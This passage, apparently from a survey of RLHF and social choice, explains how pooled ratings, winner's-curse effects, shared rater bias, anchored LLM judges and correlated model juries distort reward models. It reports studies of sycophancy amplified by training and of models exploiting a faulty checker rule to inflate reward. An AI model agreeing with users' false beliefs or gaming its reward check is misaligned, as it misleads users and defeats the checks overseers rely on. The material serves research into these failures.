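B gets the highest score, and the fitted scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B. If the developers remove C, which every rater considers worse than B, A gets the highest score instead. Pooling the raters' preferences has therefore given the reward model a decoy effect, a bias that none of the raters has.

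Halpern and colleagues describe a related proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can also change the scores. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The survey also notes that Borda count rewards answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, and critics of the rule complain that it favours bland answers.

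Pooling does work when disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The students' disagreement doesn't meet this condition, because it depends on their income and on whether the answer mentions the grant. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

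### Measuring and reducing the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the factor by which a training method's average benefit can fall short of the best possible in the worst case. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1, and raters choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If each person makes one comparison, then every training method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit. As raters become more reliable at choosing what benefits them, the worst-case factor for RLHF becomes at least about twice the lowest any method can achieve. It can be far larger when training penalizes changes to the model.

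These are worst cases, and real populations may do much better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a reply by Oko and colleagues, who call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their title. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which participants and groups bear the loss rather than how large the total is.

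One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible worst-case result. It replaces the single score with a search for a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. In the example with three answers, this method would choose A with or without the decoy. In the Pell Grant example, it would still choose the answer that leaves out the grant, because raters would prefer it more often than the only other answer. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training penalties that approximate other voting systems, so developers can choose among rules.

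Collecting more comparisons from each rater could help more than changing the rule for combining them. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13% for one version of the method. Accuracy on ordinary questions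 of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

### Random error and the best of many answers

Even if all raters wanted the same thing, the reward model's scores would contain errors, and training looks for high scores wherever they come from. The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The winner is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky, like the winning bidder at an auction who has overestimated what the item is worth. Arbuzov gives the average overstatement as

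overstatement = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m<sub>N</sub>

where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality, and m<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws).

Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so that λ is 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten answers then scores about 2.2 above average, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 3.5 above. In both cases, half of the lead is true quality. Averaging the scores of four raters with independent errors cuts error's share of the lead to a fifth and raises the true quality of the highest-scoring of ten answers from 1.1 to 1.4 above average. In this model, random error makes progress look faster than it is and wastes some of the effort, but the chosen answers still improve.

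Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores were overstated when Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. RLHF selects answers rather than instructions, but it also favors candidates that scored well partly by luck.

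### Shared error and agreeable answers

When raters share an error, training pushes the model consistently toward it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 62% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds. The table shows what happens to a model that agreed 30% of the time before training, if every agreeing answer has this lead over every correcting one.

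| Penalty strength β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Ten times as many raters would only measure the 62% more precisely. The same is true of a preference for long or confident answers.

Researchers call this tendency to agree "sycophancy". Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that several commercial assistants were sycophantic. They found a likely source in existing human preference data, where raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

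Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied how the bias in reward models' scores affects which answers are chosen. They took many questions that included a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As N grew, picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. An average over all prompts would therefore have hidden much of the problem.

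Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they hold the same false belief. If shared false beliefs matter much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but nobody has tested this. Working conditions could also give raters a common bias, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't reveal this bias, because they would all lean the same way.

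The harm from a systematic error depends on whether the model being trained can exploit it. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker wrongly accepted answers that triggered a rule about the word "python". Training collapsed when the checker accepted these answers every time, and was much slower when it accepted them 80% of the time. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the rule and learned almost normally. By contrast, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes faulty programming tests that inflated a model's reward throughout training without changing its real accuracy.

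Removing a known bias from the score can also push training towards another feature that the score still rewards, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, a developer who stops rewarding length might get shorter answers that sound more confident.

### A model as the rater

Replacing human raters with a model reduces the cost and most of the occasion noise. The main risk is that the rater model's errors will be correlated with one another and with those of the model being trained. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) simulated models that reward their own answers and found that errors tied to those answers did substantially more harm than the same number of independent errors.

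*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, from August 2026, shows how errors can pass from one judgment to the next. Eight models scored the same 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an earlier score, which had been drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores in this condition. The table shows four of them.

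| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |

The effect wasn't always anchoring in the strict sense. On one story, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.0 to 4.4 when it saw an earlier score, but an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the anchoring index would have been close to zero. Learning that the text had already failed may have affected the model more than the number did. Since the prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, lowering the mark could also be a reasonable use of information, but the second score would then no longer be an independent opinion.

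The same problem appeared in data from a company's system for checking whether messages follow its rules, where humans had labeled 441 items. When GPT-4.1 re-examined cases that an older classifier had got wrong, it corrected 21.6% of them if it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% if it did. A warning to ignore earlier judgments prevented a loss of accuracy on cases the classifier had got right. On a separate scoring task, the warning didn't help, and asking for step-by-step analysis strengthened the effect from −0.43 to −0.63. All eight judges are older models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt avoids the problem in any model.

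A model judge can also remove dissent from the ratings before training on them begins. If it picks the well-off majority's choice in 99% of comparisons about the Pell Grant, the lead for leaving the grant out rises from 1.39 to 4.6. At a β of 1, the assistant would then leave it out 99% of the time instead of 80%.

### Juries of models

Developers can ask several models to judge each answer, but the models' errors overlap, as they do on multiple-choice tests. Researchers often express this overlap as the number of independent judges the group is equivalent to, using the formula Arbuzov applied to the panel of twelve.

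| Study | Judges | Average correlation between errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited jury would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that mixing model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

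Juries can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a jury of models to check product descriptions for online shops, and the jury was more accurate than any of its members. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

Arbuzov calculates how much a jury overstates the winner's quality when it ranks 20 equally good models and each judge has its own tastes as well as random error. With one judge, the overstatement is 2.09 on the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. With ten judges, it falls to 0.66 if their tastes are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if their tastes have a correlation of 0.9. No number of judges with that correlation could bring it below 0.89. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026)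 points out that making errors less correlated does not help against a bias that all the judges share.

### Checking a judge against people

A small set of human ratings can show whether a model judge is good enough to train with. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds won't hold for every task, but 200 labelled comparisons would measure a judge's accuracy with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, which is precise enough to tell the two groups apart.

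The people and the judge should compare answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to have good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare pairs of answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the answers in those pairs separately.

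To check whether a model judge has removed real disagreement among people, a developer needs several people to judge each pair, preferably twice. If they split 80 to 20 and mostly repeat their choices a few weeks later, the disagreement is real, and a judge that always sides with the majority has removed it. The developer could also use these ratings to correct the judge's average error, as researchers use a human sample to correct a simulated survey.

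Comparing a model judge with human ratings can't reveal an error that the judge and people share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. To find such errors, Arbuzov recommends using cases with known answers and having every judge score each case several times. These scores separate each judge's noise from its bias and show how much of their error the judges share. Cases for testing sycophancy could be factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

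The developer also has to repeat these checks, because training moves the model towards answers the judge overrates, and those may have been rare in the original sample. Fresh cases help measure progress too. Hu and Tang found that when the first and current instructions were tested on 64 questions never used for selection, the gain was no longer overstated on average, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.
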